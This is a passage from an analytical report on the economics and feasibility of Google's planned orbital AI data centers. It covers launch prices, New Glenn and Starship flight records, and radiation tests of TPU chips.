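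By autumn 2026, rocket makers doubted that a surge of competition would make prices collapse, according to Aviation Week's *New Calculus Emerges For Space Launch Economics*. SpaceX's competitors want a new pricing model, as Russell (2026) reports in *The Era of Cheap, Price-Per-Kilo Launch is Over, Launchers Say*. These executives have an obvious interest in persuading customers that prices will stay high, but at least one of their companies has raised its own. Rocket Lab, which Google's team had named as one of the newcomers likely to hasten price declines, raised the price of a dedicated flight on Neutron, a rocket that has yet to fly, from $55 million to $70 million. It cited strong demand and a shortage of launches, according to Gorman (2026) in *Rocket Lab Ups Neutron Launch Price Ahead of ‘27 Debut*.

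The launch shortage explains much of this, because a new competitor can fill its flights without charging less than its rivals. Foust (2026), in *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9*, reports that demand for launches already exceeds supply and that commercial customers can effectively no longer buy a Falcon 9. Starship will at first be busy with SpaceX's own satellites and NASA's Moon missions. Kasaboski (2026), in *SpaceX’s Starship*, also expects the rocket to affect prices less than the satellite industry anticipates.

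The longer record of launch prices is mixed. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes an analysis by a researcher named Kim of what NASA paid for launches between 1996 and 2024. After inflation, the price per kilogram rose by about 2.8% a year, and Kim found no significant change after a new launch provider entered the market in 2016. NASA paid an average of $152,000 per kilogram, but its missions had special requirements and often distant destinations, so they differ greatly from launches of identical satellites in batches to low Earth orbit.

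Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about the American market in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, which uses a model to estimate how prices and innovation would have developed with and without SpaceX. They found that the government gained significantly when SpaceX began competing with United Launch Alliance (ULA), until then the government's only supplier of larger rockets. The competition also doubled the probability that ULA would develop a cheaper rocket. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since prices can rise and still be lower than they would have been under a monopoly.

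Competition has lowered launch prices before, but it took a rival with a much cheaper rocket. For Google to get $200 per kilogram, a second company would probably have to come close to Starship's costs and have spare capacity. Blue Origin is the most likely candidate. Foust reports that the company wants to fly a larger version of New Glenn more than 100 times a year, though it has given no date for reaching that rate. The high prices of 2026 are weak evidence about prices in 2035, because the shortage may well be over by then, but they show that SpaceX's margin won't shrink merely because competitors have announced rockets.

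### Who would buy 1,800 Starship flights

The forecast also depends on finding customers for 370,000 tons of launches, far more than existing demand. The 120 New Glenn flights that Amazon bought in December could carry at most 5,400 tons to low Earth orbit, or 1.5% of the total. Novaspace's *Will Super-Heavy Launch Vehicles expand the space economy or concentrate market power?* argues that smaller rockets serve most current demand and that today's market doesn't need rockets of Starship's size.

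A giant rocket is a good investment only if its owner can fill it. The Aerospace Corporation (2026), an American research organization, compares the largest rockets with two precedents. Shipping companies profited from ships that carry more than 20,000 containers, but Airbus lost money on the A380 jumbo jet because airlines came to prefer smaller aircraft on direct routes. The organization considers the future of the largest rockets still uncertain.

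Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that launched mass is unlikely to keep growing so fast without large commercial constellations from companies other than SpaceX, and suggest that orbital AI computing could be one of them. The argument is partly circular, because orbital data centers need cheap launches, and launches become cheap only if someone is already launching on that scale. At the Starlink ratio of 21 kg per kilowatt, 370,000 tons would amount to about 18 GW of satellites, or 9 GW at the 41 kg per kilowatt of the independent middle design.

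Early buyers can break this kind of circle if they are willing to pay more than the eventual price. Solar panels had such buyers for decades, first space programs and later customers with government subsidies. On the learning curve, launches would cost roughly $108 billion in total as the price falls from $1,800 to $200 per kilogram, or $34 billion more than if every ton had cost $200 per kilogram from the start. A few large technology companies could afford that between them. But if the price is still $1,800 after 4,300 tons, the less favorable starting point above, the total is nearly $1.2 trillion.

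SpaceX could also break the circle alone, because it can launch its own satellites at cost. Foust reports that it plans to fill Starships with new Starlinks and with Starmind, its orbital data center satellites. Each of these flights would add to the launched mass counted in Google's learning curve and give SpaceX practice in reusing the rocket, but would also use capacity that SpaceX could otherwise sell. If Starmind succeeds, Google will be asking a direct competitor in orbital computing for a low launch price. Terzi and Nicoli also note that a dominant company that keeps prices high reduces the amount other customers launch, which slows the fall in costs.

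## Launch prices in 2026 and the New Glenn flight

A customer who fills a large rocket to its rated maximum in 2026 pays about $1,500 to $3,200 per kilogram to low Earth orbit. Cargoes are usually lighter than that maximum, so most customers pay more per kilogram. A place on a shared flight costs $7,000 per kilogram. In 2029, Google would probably pay about ten to twenty times its target of $200 per kilogram, even with a full rocket.

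### What launches sell for

SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 flight at $74 million, according to the investor Tunguz. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, puts the rocket's capacity at about 23 tons to low Earth orbit. That works out to $3,200 per kilogram, a little below the $3,600 in Google's paper. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* gives a lower figure of $2,700 to $3,000, but at $74 million per flight, the rocket would have to carry 25 to 27 tons to reach it.

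Zou and Burch report that the prospectus also lists the $2,700 figure, along with $1,400 per kilogram for Falcon Heavy. Multiplying these by the rockets' capacities of 23 and 64 tons gives $62 million and $90 million per flight, which match SpaceX's 2018 list prices. The prospectus cites a 2018 NASA paper on launch costs among its sources, so both figures are probably eight years old. Falcon Heavy's list price is now above $150 million, or at least $2,300 per kilogram.

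SpaceX charges $350,000 to carry up to 50 kg to a sun-synchronous orbit on a shared flight, and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. This is the closest thing to a standard freight rate in the launch business. A customer with a 10 kg satellite still pays the full $350,000, or $35,000 per kilogram.

Blue Origin publishes no price for New Glenn. *New Glenn*, an encyclopedia article, gives $68 million to $110 million per launch, or about $1,500 to $2,450 per kilogram with a full load of 45 tons. The low end is hard to believe because Rocket Lab is asking $70 million for Neutron, a much smaller rocket, and Falcon 9, which has half of New Glenn's capacity, lists for $74 million.

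Less evidence is available on Starship's costs, and New Space Economy notes that SpaceX's filing contains no verified cost per kilogram for it. *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes the satellite analyst Tim Farrar, who thinks each launch may cost SpaceX as much as $100 million until it can fully reuse the rocket. With a load of 100 tons, that is $1,000 per kilogram. Customers would pay more, since this is SpaceX's own cost. At a 50% margin, the price would be $2,000 per kilogram, not much below what Falcon Heavy customers pay.

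| Launch | Launch price | Load (tons) | Price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, rated capacity | $74 million | 23 | $3,200 |
| Falcon Heavy, rated capacity | over $150 million | 64 | over $2,300 |
| Shared SpaceX flight, sun-synchronous orbit | $350,000 | 0.05 | $7,000 |
| New Glenn, rated capacity | $68–110 million | 45 | $1,500–2,450 |
| Starship without full reuse (estimated launch cost, not price) | up to $100 million | 100 | up to $1,000 |

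List prices are also a poor guide to availability, since commercial customers can effectively no longer buy a Falcon 9. A buyer who needs a flight soon may have to pay more than the list price, or may not find a seller.

### Why customers pay more than the paper price

SpaceX calls its rated capacities theoretical and warns that the actual payload depends on the trajectory, the weather and other conditions. The ratings for Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy also assume that SpaceX discards the boosters. Landing a booster requires reserving some fuel, so the rocket carries less payload. Dividing the list price of a reusable Falcon 9 by 23 tons, its capacity when the booster is discarded, therefore understates the price per ton.

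SpaceX's figures for 2025 give a more realistic load. It launched about 1,900 tons of its own payload on 122 flights, nearly all of them for Starlink, or 15.6 tons per flight. SpaceX designs these satellites to fill the rocket, so few customers could carry more per flight. At the list price of $74 million, a flight with that load costs $4,700 per kilogram. Outside customers launched 312 tons on 43 flights, or 7.3 tons per flight, which would be about $10,000 per kilogram at the same price. Their average load is low partly because some of these payloads went to high orbits, where a Falcon 9 can carry much less.

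The price per kilogram can vary widely even among low orbits. Firefly Aerospace charges $19 million to launch its small Alpha rocket to any low orbit. Zou and Burch report that Alpha can carry 1,030 kg to an ordinary orbit at 300 km but only 630 kg to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 km, which raises the price per kilogram from about $18,400 to about $30,200.

Cargo volume is also a limit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubt that Falcon rockets could bring prices down to $200, because bulky cargo fills them before it reaches their weight limit. New Glenn's payload bay is 7 m wide and Falcon 9's is 5.2 m, so New Glenn has about 80% more floor area. That should help with AI satellites, whose panels and radiators are large for their weight even when folded. Blue Origin's *New Glenn Payload User's Guide* (2018) includes adapters and dispensers (frames that hold a stack of satellites and release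 them in orbit) in the 45 tons, which leaves less weight for the satellites themselves.

The launch price doesn't cover all of the customer's costs. Zou and Burch list insurance, testing, licensing, and fuel for reaching the final orbit among the possible extras. Insurance could be expensive for Google. At JLL's figure of $25,000 per kilowatt, the computing hardware alone in five 100 kW satellites would be worth about $12.5 million.

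### The learning curve against actual prices

Google's learning curve starts in 2018 at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tons launched, with a learning rate of 20%. The $1,800 is probably the $1,400 in SpaceX's prospectus, adjusted for inflation. SpaceX has launched far more than 400 tons since then, so the curve implies a 2026 price that can be checked.

SpaceX reports launching 1,210 tons of payload in 2023, 1,700 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025. Its 2025 figure is more credible than the total of about 3,900 tons for SpaceX implied by the University of Cambridge's worldwide total. At that tonnage, SpaceX's 165 flights that year would have averaged 23.6 tons each, more than a Falcon 9's rated maximum.

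Adding the three years to the original 400 tons gives 5,523 tons, or 3.8 doublings. On Google's curve, the price should then be about $770 per kilogram. The true total is higher, because this leaves out 2018 to 2022 and 2026. If SpaceX carried about 750 tons in 2022 (assuming 2023's average load) and as much in 2026 as in 2025, the total is about 8,500 tons and the predicted price is $670. Google's full range of learning rates, 18 to 24%, widens the prediction to between $540 and $850.

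Actual prices are three or more times as high. A full Falcon Heavy costs over $2,300 per kilogram and a full Falcon 9 about $3,200. Tracking the price of a single rocket over time avoids the problem of rated capacity. Falcon 9's list price rose from $62 million in 2018 to $74 million in 2026, while American consumer prices rose by roughly 30%, so the price fell by about 8% after inflation. The curve implies a fall of 57 to 63% over the same period. Across about four doublings, an 8% fall is a learning rate of only 2%.

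One reply is that SpaceX's costs have kept falling and the company has kept the savings. This is probably partly true. SpaceX does not disclose what it spends on an additional Falcon 9 flight, but Live in the Future cites outside estimates of $15 million to $28 million. At a price of $74 million, SpaceX would keep 62 to 80% as margin, in line with the highest estimate Google's team used, 75%.

But this explains only part of the gap, because Falcon 9 would be above the curve even if SpaceX gave up its entire margin. With a typical Starlink load of 15.6 tons, the estimated launch cost is about $960 to $1,800 per kilogram. To match the curve's $770, SpaceX would have to sell the flight for $12 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of its cost.

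*SpaceX IPO* (Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor, 2026) finds that the company's filing leaves key questions about launch cost unresolved. Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reports that the launch business brought in roughly $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money. Tunguz attributes the loss to Starship development, so it doesn't show that Falcon flights are unprofitable. SpaceX's revenues also don't show what Starlink's launches cost, because the company records no payment for them and adds their cost to the value of the satellites.

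The result is less damaging to Google's forecast than it appears, because Terzi and Nicoli found that costs fall slowly within a family of rockets and drop when customers move to a cheaper one, and SpaceX has not yet brought a successor to Falcon Heavy to market. The first commercial price for Starship will be a better test. On Google's curve, it should be around $700 per kilogram, or $70 million for a 100-ton load. If Farrar is right that a launch costs SpaceX up to $100 million, the early price will be well above Google's figure. Until then, the curve is a poor guide to prices in contracts signed in 2026.

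### An estimate for the 2029 flight

The estimate below is only an illustration because the contract price is secret. It uses the reported price of $68 million to $110 million and Google's assumption that a satellite lasts five years. The starting point for the satellites' mass is the Starlink v2 mini's ratio of about 20.5 kg per kilowatt.

A full load of 45 tons would then supply about 2,190 kW, about as much as 22 satellites of 100 kW each. Spread over five years, the launch would cost about $6,200 to $10,000 per kilowatt per year. The most expensive ground electricity in Google's comparison costs about $3,000 per kilowatt per year.

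However, New Glenn cannot take 45 tons to Google's sun-synchronous orbit. Blue Origin's guide lists that capacity for a circular orbit at 200 km, tilted 51.6° to the equator, and has no figure for sun-synchronous orbits. Firefly's Alpha can carry 39% less to a sun-synchronous orbit than to low Earth orbit. If New Glenn lost the same share of its capacity, it could carry 27.5 tons.

New Glenn should do better than that, because its second stage burns hydrogen, which gives more push per kilogram of fuel. Reaching a sun-synchronous orbit at 650 km, the altitude in Google's paper, takes roughly 600 meters per second of extra speed. About 350 of that replaces lost help from the Earth's spin, and the climb takes the other 250. With an exhaust speed of about 4,400 meters per second, the rocket equation gives the loss in the total mass that reaches orbit:

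share of mass lost = 1 − e^(−600 ÷ 4,400) ≈ 13%

The empty stage weighs the same in any orbit, so the whole loss comes out of the cargo. Assuming the empty stage weighs 25 tons, the loss is 13% of the combined 70 tons, or about 9 tons, which leaves 36 tons for the satellites and their dispenser. That puts the price per kilogram at $1,900 to $3,050, compared with $2,500 to $4,000 for the 27.5-ton case.

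The table shows the launched power price, Google's measure of launch cost per kilowatt per year, at each of these capacities. It also includes a full load of heavier satellites, which weigh 41 kg per kilowatt as in the independent middle design, and a flight with only five satellites.

| Cargo | Total power (kW) | Launched power price at $68 million | Launched power price at $110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
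| 45 tons, ordinary low orbit, Starlink ratio | 2,190 | $6,200 | $10,000 |
| 36 tons, sun-synchronous, Starlink ratio | 1,750 | $7,800 | $12,500 |
| 27.5 tons, sun-synchronous, Starlink ratio | 1,340 | $10,200 | $16,400 |
| 36 tons, sun-synchronous, 41 kg/kW | 880 | $15,500 | $25,100 |
| Five 100 kW satellites | 500 | $27,200 | $44,000 |

The number of satellites matters more than the rocket's capacity. Five satellites would weigh about 10 tons at the Starlink ratio and 20 at the heavier one, and New Glenn could lift either load to a sun-synchronous orbit. Correcting for the orbit therefore doesn't change the last row, because Google would pay for the same flight and get the same 500 kW. The press reports say only that the rocket will carry several satellites, which sounds closer to five than to the 17 that would fit within 36 tons. At $110 million, a flight with five would cost about 15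 times as much per kilowatt as the most expensive ground electricity and 77 times as much as the cheapest.

A dedicated flight could still make sense. At SpaceX's shared rate of $7,000 per kilogram, launching 10 tons of satellites would cost about $70 million, and 20 tons about $140 million. A whole New Glenn at $110 million becomes cheaper at just under 16 tons, even if SpaceX were willing to sell that much space on shared flights.

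Amazon's order provides a rough check on the price. Amazon (2026) bought 50 flights on the current New Glenn and 70 on a larger version that has not yet flown, all for 2029 or later. The companies did not publish the contract's value, but it could exceed $10 billion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026). At $10 billion, the average is about $83 million per launch, which is within the range used here. The check is weak because the $10 billion is an estimate by the research firm Quilty Space, which may have relied on the same public prices. The contract also includes launch and manufacturing infrastructure for Amazon, and a customer ordering 120 flights can negotiate a lower price per flight than one ordering a single flight.

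Google's price per kilogram for a full load could be higher than these estimates. Blue Origin wrote in its guide, before New Glenn's first flight, that early missions would carry less than the full capacity while the company held fuel in reserve. Failures and delays have since left the company with few flights in which to release those reserves. But Google might have negotiated a discount as an early customer with a prominent project.

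### How far prices are from $200

A full New Glenn costs 7.5 to 12 times Google's target of $200 per kilogram in an ordinary low orbit, and 9 to 20 times the target in a sun-synchronous orbit, according to the estimates above. To meet the target with 36 tons on board, Blue Origin would have to sell the entire flight for about $7 million. Rocket Lab spent an average of $4.8 million per launch in 2025, mostly on Electron, which carries 300 kg. New Glenn uses up a second stage on every flight, so reusing the booster alone is unlikely to bring its price near $7 million.

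Jeff Bezos, who owns Blue Origin, gives a similar figure for the gap. Quartz (2026) reports that he thinks data centers in space are realistic but that launch costs must first fall by a factor of ten. Quartz does not give the launch price he started from. A tenfold cut from the price of a full New Glenn in an ordinary low orbit would give $150 to $245 per kilogram, a range that includes Google's target. The same cut from Falcon 9's $3,200 would give $320. At either price, launching a Starlink-like satellite would cost about as much as ground electricity. Bezos has a commercial interest in orbital computing but little reason to exaggerate the cost of his own company's rockets, so his estimate is useful support for the size of the gap.

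Bezos doesn't think cheaper launches would be enough. According to another Quartz article (2026), he considers AI chips too expensive for orbital data centers to be cost-effective. He also says energy, now less than 15% of a data center's cost, must become a larger share. At the current share, free electricity in orbit would save a company less than 15% of its costs, and that saving, plus any savings on land and buildings, would have to cover the launch and the satellites.

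## Flight records of New Glenn and Starship

Google's forecast depends on a rocket that flies about 180 times a year, with each vehicle making at least ten flights. By early December 2026, New Glenn had flown three times in all. Starship had made four test flights that year by mid-November.

### New Glenn's three flights

Blue Origin first launched New Glenn in January 2025. The rocket reached orbit, but the company lost the booster, the first stage that it means to land and reuse. On the second flight, in November 2025, New Glenn launched two small NASA probes bound for Mars, and the booster landed on a ship. Until then, only SpaceX had landed the booster of an orbital rocket vertically, according to *How Important Is Blue Origin’s Second New Glenn Launch?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

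New Glenn's third flight, on 19 April 2026, was Blue Origin's first with a used booster, as Ars Technica's *Blue Origin's rocket reuse achievement marred by upper stage failure* (2026) reports. SpaceX had launched more than 30 Falcon 9s before it reused one. But the second stage of New Glenn then failed, and the cargo, a satellite for the mobile phone network that AST SpaceMobile is building, was left in the wrong orbit.

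One New Glenn booster has flown twice, and Blue Origin designed the boosters for at least 25 flights each. For a customer like Google, the second stage is the more immediate worry, because it is new on every flight and has to put the satellites in a precise orbit.

### The explosion in May and the rebuilding

On 28 May 2026, a New Glenn exploded on its Florida pad during a hot-fire test, in which engineers run the engines while the rocket stays fixed to the ground. According to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year's end* (2026), the blast destroyed the rocket and the machine that carries it to the pad and raises it, toppled a lightning tower and damaged the base of the main support tower.

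The parts that take longest to replace survived. Dave Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, reported in the company's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026) that the fuel and oxygen tanks were in good shape, and so were the twice-flown booster and three second stages in a nearby hangar. Blue Origin kept building and storing stages, so it should have rockets available when the pad is ready.

By August, engineers had traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve on one of the booster's seven engines and designed a small modification that can also be fitted to existing engines. This fault has no obvious connection with the April failure, which happened in the second stage. In July, NASA agreed to let Blue Origin fire that stage on a test stand in Mississippi (NASA, 2026). These tests could help the company find problems before a launch.

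Blue Origin is changing the pad as it rebuilds it. Crews will join the two stages horizontally, lift the rocket upright with a crane and then add the cargo. Limp expects this method to allow more frequent launches too.

He had promised a flight before the end of 2026. In early November he told staff that the target was now January 2027, partly because summer weather had slowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). By then crews had repaired and restacked the support tower. If Blue Origin meets the new date, it will launch nearly eight months after the explosion, which is quick for this much damage.

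### The queue ahead of Google

Google's launch is one small order among many. Amazon bought 120 flights in December, on top of 24 already under contract for the first generation of its Leo satellites. Amazon needs launches soon. *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Leo is behind schedule because launches have been hard to find, and that a United Launch Alliance rocket carrying 40 of the satellites failed in November.

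In 2025, the U.S. Space Force assigned Blue Origin seven national security launches, on the condition that New Glenn is certified first. EnduroSat has its two dedicated flights. AST SpaceMobile has more satellites to launch, and NASA is relying on Blue Origin for a lander in its Artemis Moon program.

Amazon's first 24 flights, the Space Force's seven and EnduroSat's two add up to 33, not counting any for AST SpaceMobile or NASA. Flying all 33 between January 2027 and the end of March 2029 would take about 15 launches a year, and Blue Origin has never launched New Glenn more than twice in a calendar year. If the January launch happens on schedule, New Glenn's launches will have averaged about eight months apart. At that rate, it would fly four times in that period.

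Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026) reports that Blue Origin wants to be able to launch several times a week by the end of the decade. The company has asked the Federal Aviation Administration to raise the limit at its existing pad from 12 flights to 50. It is also building a second pad for a larger New Glenn and a factory that could make 150 of that rocket's second stages a year. According to Blue Origin (2025), the larger rocket will carry more than 70 tons to low Earth orbit.

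Google doesn't have to wait for the whole queue to clear. Some of the other flights will probably take place after 2029, and a launch company can fit in a customer whose cargo is ready when another's is late. Google also needs just one rocket, and Blue Origin has about two years of flying to prove it. But the first quarter of 2029 is close to when Amazon's new series begins, and the Space Force and NASA may have stronger claims to an early slot.

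Google's 2029 date can still be met if the rebuilding now under way runs a few months late. It would be harder to meet after a second accident like the one in May, because Blue Origin has only one pad for the current rocket. If New Glenn were still flying only twice a year in 2028, Google would launch on time only if Blue Origin put it ahead of customers who had been waiting longer.

### Starship in 2026

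SpaceX made its 11th Starship test flight in October 2025 and its 15th on 13 November 2026. Flights 12 through 15 all used the current, third version of the rocket. Google's cost estimate is for Starship 4, a later version.

Starship's Flight 15 was the most relevant to launch costs. It placed 26 Starlink V3 satellites in orbit, and after about 22.5 hours the launch tower caught the upper stage in its mechanical arms (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage After Booster Explodes in Gulf*, 2026). *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time* (Jewett, 2026) calls it a major milestone.

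SpaceX had hoped to recover both stages, which nobody has yet done on a single flight. It called off the booster catch for safety reasons and steered the booster into the sea, according to *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026). SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights in 2024 and 2025, and flew two of those boosters again, but all three were older versions. It has not recovered a booster of the current version.

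The table compares this record with Google's projection. It assumes that each Starlink V3 weighs about 2 tons.

| | Starship's record to mid-November 2026 | Google's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a year | 4 | 180 |
| Cargo per flight | about 52 tons (Flight 15) | 200 tons |
| Most flights by one booster | 2 | 10 to 100 |
| Most flights by one upper stage | 1 | 10 to 100 |

The gap in total cargo is wider than the gap in any single row. Four flights with Flight 15's load would carry about 210 tons in a year, while Google's projection requires 36,000. Test flights are a poor measure of capacity, though, because SpaceX flies them to learn about the rocket and has little reason to fill them.

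The upper-stage catch matters more to Google's argument than the number of flights, because Google's 1% refurbishment figure comes from Falcon 9, whose reused parts never reach orbit. SpaceX can now inspect a stage that has been through reentry and see how much of the heat shield needs replacing. The catch shows that SpaceX can recover the stage in one piece, but not that flying it again will be cheap. A second flight of the same stage after a few weeks of light repairs would be much better evidence of low reuse costs.

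### How flight rate and reuse affect price

A launch company pays for its factories, pads and most of its staff whether it flies twice a year or a hundred times. With these fixed costs added to the earlier formula for reuse, the cost of one flight is roughly:

launch cost per flight = yearly fixed costs ÷ flights a year + booster's building cost ÷ number of uses + new second stage + fuel and refurbishment

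Blue Origin, for example, is spending $330 million on a factory for second stages. Spread over ten years, that adds $220,000 to the cost of each stage if the factory makes 150 a year, but $3.3 million if it makes ten.

The next table applies the formula to a rocket like New Glenn. Blue Origin does not publish its costs, so the inputs are illustrative: $600 million a year in fixed costs, $100 million to build a booster, $25 million for a second stage, and $10 million for fuel and refurbishment. The fixed costs are not high for a company with more than 5,000 employees in Florida. At $150,000 each, those employees would cost $750 million a year, although many work on other projects.

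| Flights a year | Uses per booster | Fixed costs per flight | Booster cost per flight | Everything else | Launch cost per flight | Launch cost per kg with 45 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | $200 million | $50 million | $35 million | $285 million | $6,300 |
| 12 | 5 | $50 million | $20 million | $35 million | $105 million | $2,300 |
| 50 | 25 | $12 million | $4 million | $35 million | $51 million | $1,130 |
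| 150 | 25 | $4 million | $4 million | $35 million | $43 million | $960 |

Going from three flights a year to 12 saves $180 million per flight, while going from 50 to 150 saves only $8 million. On these inputs, Blue Origin would lose a lot of money at its reported prices if it flew three times a year, and would roughly cover its costs at 12. Amazon's order competes with Google's for launch dates, but it also helps Google because 120 extra flights would cover a large share of the fixed costs.

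Even at 150 flights a year, the launch cost in this example is almost five times Google's target of $200 per kilogram, mostly because New Glenn discards its second stage. To reach the target, Blue Origin would have to make that stage far more cheaply or start reusing it, but a factory for 150 stages a year suggests that it plans to keep discarding them. Starship avoids this recurring cost if SpaceX can reuse both stages, so one upper-stage catch may affect prices in the 2030s more than several New Glenn launches.

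### Falcon 9 as a precedent

New Glenn has reached its intended orbit in two of three attempts. Three flights are too few to establish its reliability, since this result is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 9 to 99%. The flight record also can't show how quickly Blue Origin will be able to launch once it has a working pad and a stock of finished rockets.

Falcon 9's history is encouraging on both counts. In September 2016, SpaceX lost a Falcon 9 and its cargo in an explosion on a Florida pad, also while preparing for an engine test. SpaceX resumed flights four and a half months later and made 18 in 2017, up from eight in 2016. But SpaceX, unlike Blue Origin, could use another pad and had already launched its rocket more than 25 times.

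SpaceX also took just over four years to go from its first reflight of a Falcon 9 booster, in March 2017, to a booster's tenth flight, in May 2021. At the same pace, a New Glenn booster would make its tenth flight in mid-2030. SpaceX would also have ample time to fly a Starship ten times before the mid-2030s, if the upper stage is no harder to refurbish than a Falcon booster.

The flight rate is the more demanding requirement. Falcon rockets flew 26 times in 2020 and 165 times in 2025, growth of about 45% a year. If Starship grew that fast from four flights in 2026, it would make about 350 flights by the end of 2035, a fifth of the 1,800 that Google's forecast requires. If each of those flights carried 200 tons, the price on Google's learning curve would be about $340 per kilogram. To reach 1,800 flights from the same start, Starship's flight rate would have to grow 80% a year for nine years.

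This result depends heavily on the starting point, and four test flights are an unusually low one. SpaceX already flies another rocket several times a week, and it has its own satellites to fill the early Starships. If it flew Starship 25 times in 2027 and the number of flights grew 45% a year after that, the total by the end of 2035 would be about 1,500, and the curve would give roughly $215 per kilogram. The number of Starship flights in 2027 will therefore be far more informative about Google's forecast than the four in 2026.

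## Radiation tests and the first satellite in orbit

Cheaper launches would help Google only if its chips keep working in orbit for years, because a satellite that fails early spreads its launch cost over less time. Google has tested the chips in a proton beam on the ground and has had a small satellite in orbit since October 2026.

### The proton-beam test

Radiation harms chips in two ways. Over the years it builds up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which degrades the chip. A single particle can also instantly change a value without damaging the chip. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Trillium, the sixth generation of Google's TPU, for both effects. At a cyclotron in Davis, California, they aimed protons with an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV) at a working TPU system. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of memory beside it. During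 the test the chips ran memory checks, heavy calculations and a complete AI model.

Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads. Google's team estimates that a chip in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, or 750 rad over five years. The memory, the part most sensitive to accumulated dose, began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, about 13 years' worth. One chip received 15,000 rad, a hundred years' worth, and the dose caused no permanent failure.

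These margins are wide enough that accumulated radiation probably won't end a satellite's service. But the beam delivered between 2 and 1,000 rad a minute, so the chips received a five-year dose in somewhere between 45 seconds and six hours and had no time to age in other ways. The beam also contained only protons, whereas heavier cosmic-ray particles will also strike chips in orbit. The result applies only to Trillium, so Google will have to test its newer TPUs separately. Chips used to become less sensitive to single particles as their circuits shrank, but the team notes that this trend does not hold beyond the 5-nanometer generation.

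### Silent errors

The more troublesome finding was silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result with no warning. Google's team saw this about once per 17 rad while running AI models. At 150 rad a year, each chip would have about nine silent errors a year.

The table converts the team's measurements into yearly rates and applies them to a satellite with 64 chips. The figure of 64 is illustrative, but NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that Google eventually wants dozens of TPUs on each satellite.

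| Type of error | Average dose per error | Errors per chip per year | Errors on a 64-chip satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 17 rad | 8.8 | 1.5 a day |
| Memory error detected but not corrected | 44 rad | 3.4 | 4 a week |
| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | 0.03 | 2 a year |

The ordinary server that controls the TPUs would crash more often than the TPUs themselves. The team's figures for the server's processor and memory imply a crash about every 17 months.

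A silent error does limited harm when a model is answering queries, because it may spoil one answer but the next query starts again from the same stored model. The team calculates that at one query per second, roughly one answer in 3 million would be affected, a rate it considers probably acceptable.

Training is more vulnerable because it adjusts the model's internal numbers over many steps, each building on the last. The chips also combine their results, so one wrong value can spread to all of them and remain in the model. If each of the 81 satellites in Google's illustrative cluster had 64 chips, the cluster would have about five silent errors an hour and an uncorrectable memory error every half hour. The operator can recover from a memory error by going back to the last saved copy of the model, losing only the work done since then, but wouldn't know to do this after a silent error.

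Silent corruption also happens in ground data centers, where radiation is not the only cause, so Google could build on existing work. But the team says that the effect on training, and how well countermeasures work, need further study. The simplest safeguard, doing every calculation twice and comparing the results, would halve each satellite's useful work. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, that would double Google's launched power price from $810 to $1,620 per kilowatt per year for the same useful computing. A check that used a tenth of the computing would raise it only to $900. As far as radiation is concerned, answering queries is therefore an easier business to start in orbit than training.

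### The satellite launched in October 2026

SpaceX launched the first Suncatcher prototype on 1 October 2026, on a shared Falcon 9 flight from Vandenberg in California. NPR describes it as about the size of a refrigerator, with four TPUs on board. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that engineers shook the satellite along all three axes before the launch to imitate a rocket's vibration. They also tested it in a vacuum chamber that reproduces conditions in space. Beals called the flight "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space.

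The satellite generates up to 1 kW. According to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026), that is enough to run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. NPR puts the limit at 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. Both accounts may be right, since a satellite this small can easily be short of both power and cooling.

After three weeks of checks, Google's engineers sent up a request for a haiku. Gemma 4, an AI model that Google makes freely available, wrote one on board, and the satellite sent it down while passing over Svalbard in the Arctic. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, calls it the first AI response from a data center TPU in orbit. The team then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's systems.

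The demonstration shows that at least one TPU and its supporting equipment survived the launch and their first weeks in space. Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) goes much too far in concluding that Google has confirmed the viability of large AI data centers in orbit. A data center has to run its chips around the clock. In a burst of 15 or 20 minutes, the satellite's structure can absorb some of the heat and release it later, so the haiku doesn't show that the radiators could keep up with a chip running continuously.

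Google had not yet run its main heat and radiation tests at the start of November, and no results appear to have come out since. It hopes to operate the satellite for a year. The temperature readings should be useful because they will show how much heat the radiators shed. The radiation readings will probably be less useful. If one TPU runs for 20 minutes in each orbit of about 100 minutes, the beam test results imply fewer than two silent errors in a year. Even a chip running nonstop would have only about nine. A year in orbit could reveal an error rate many times higher than expected, but it can't improve much on the estimate from the beam test, which recorded 203 uncorrectable memory errors alone.

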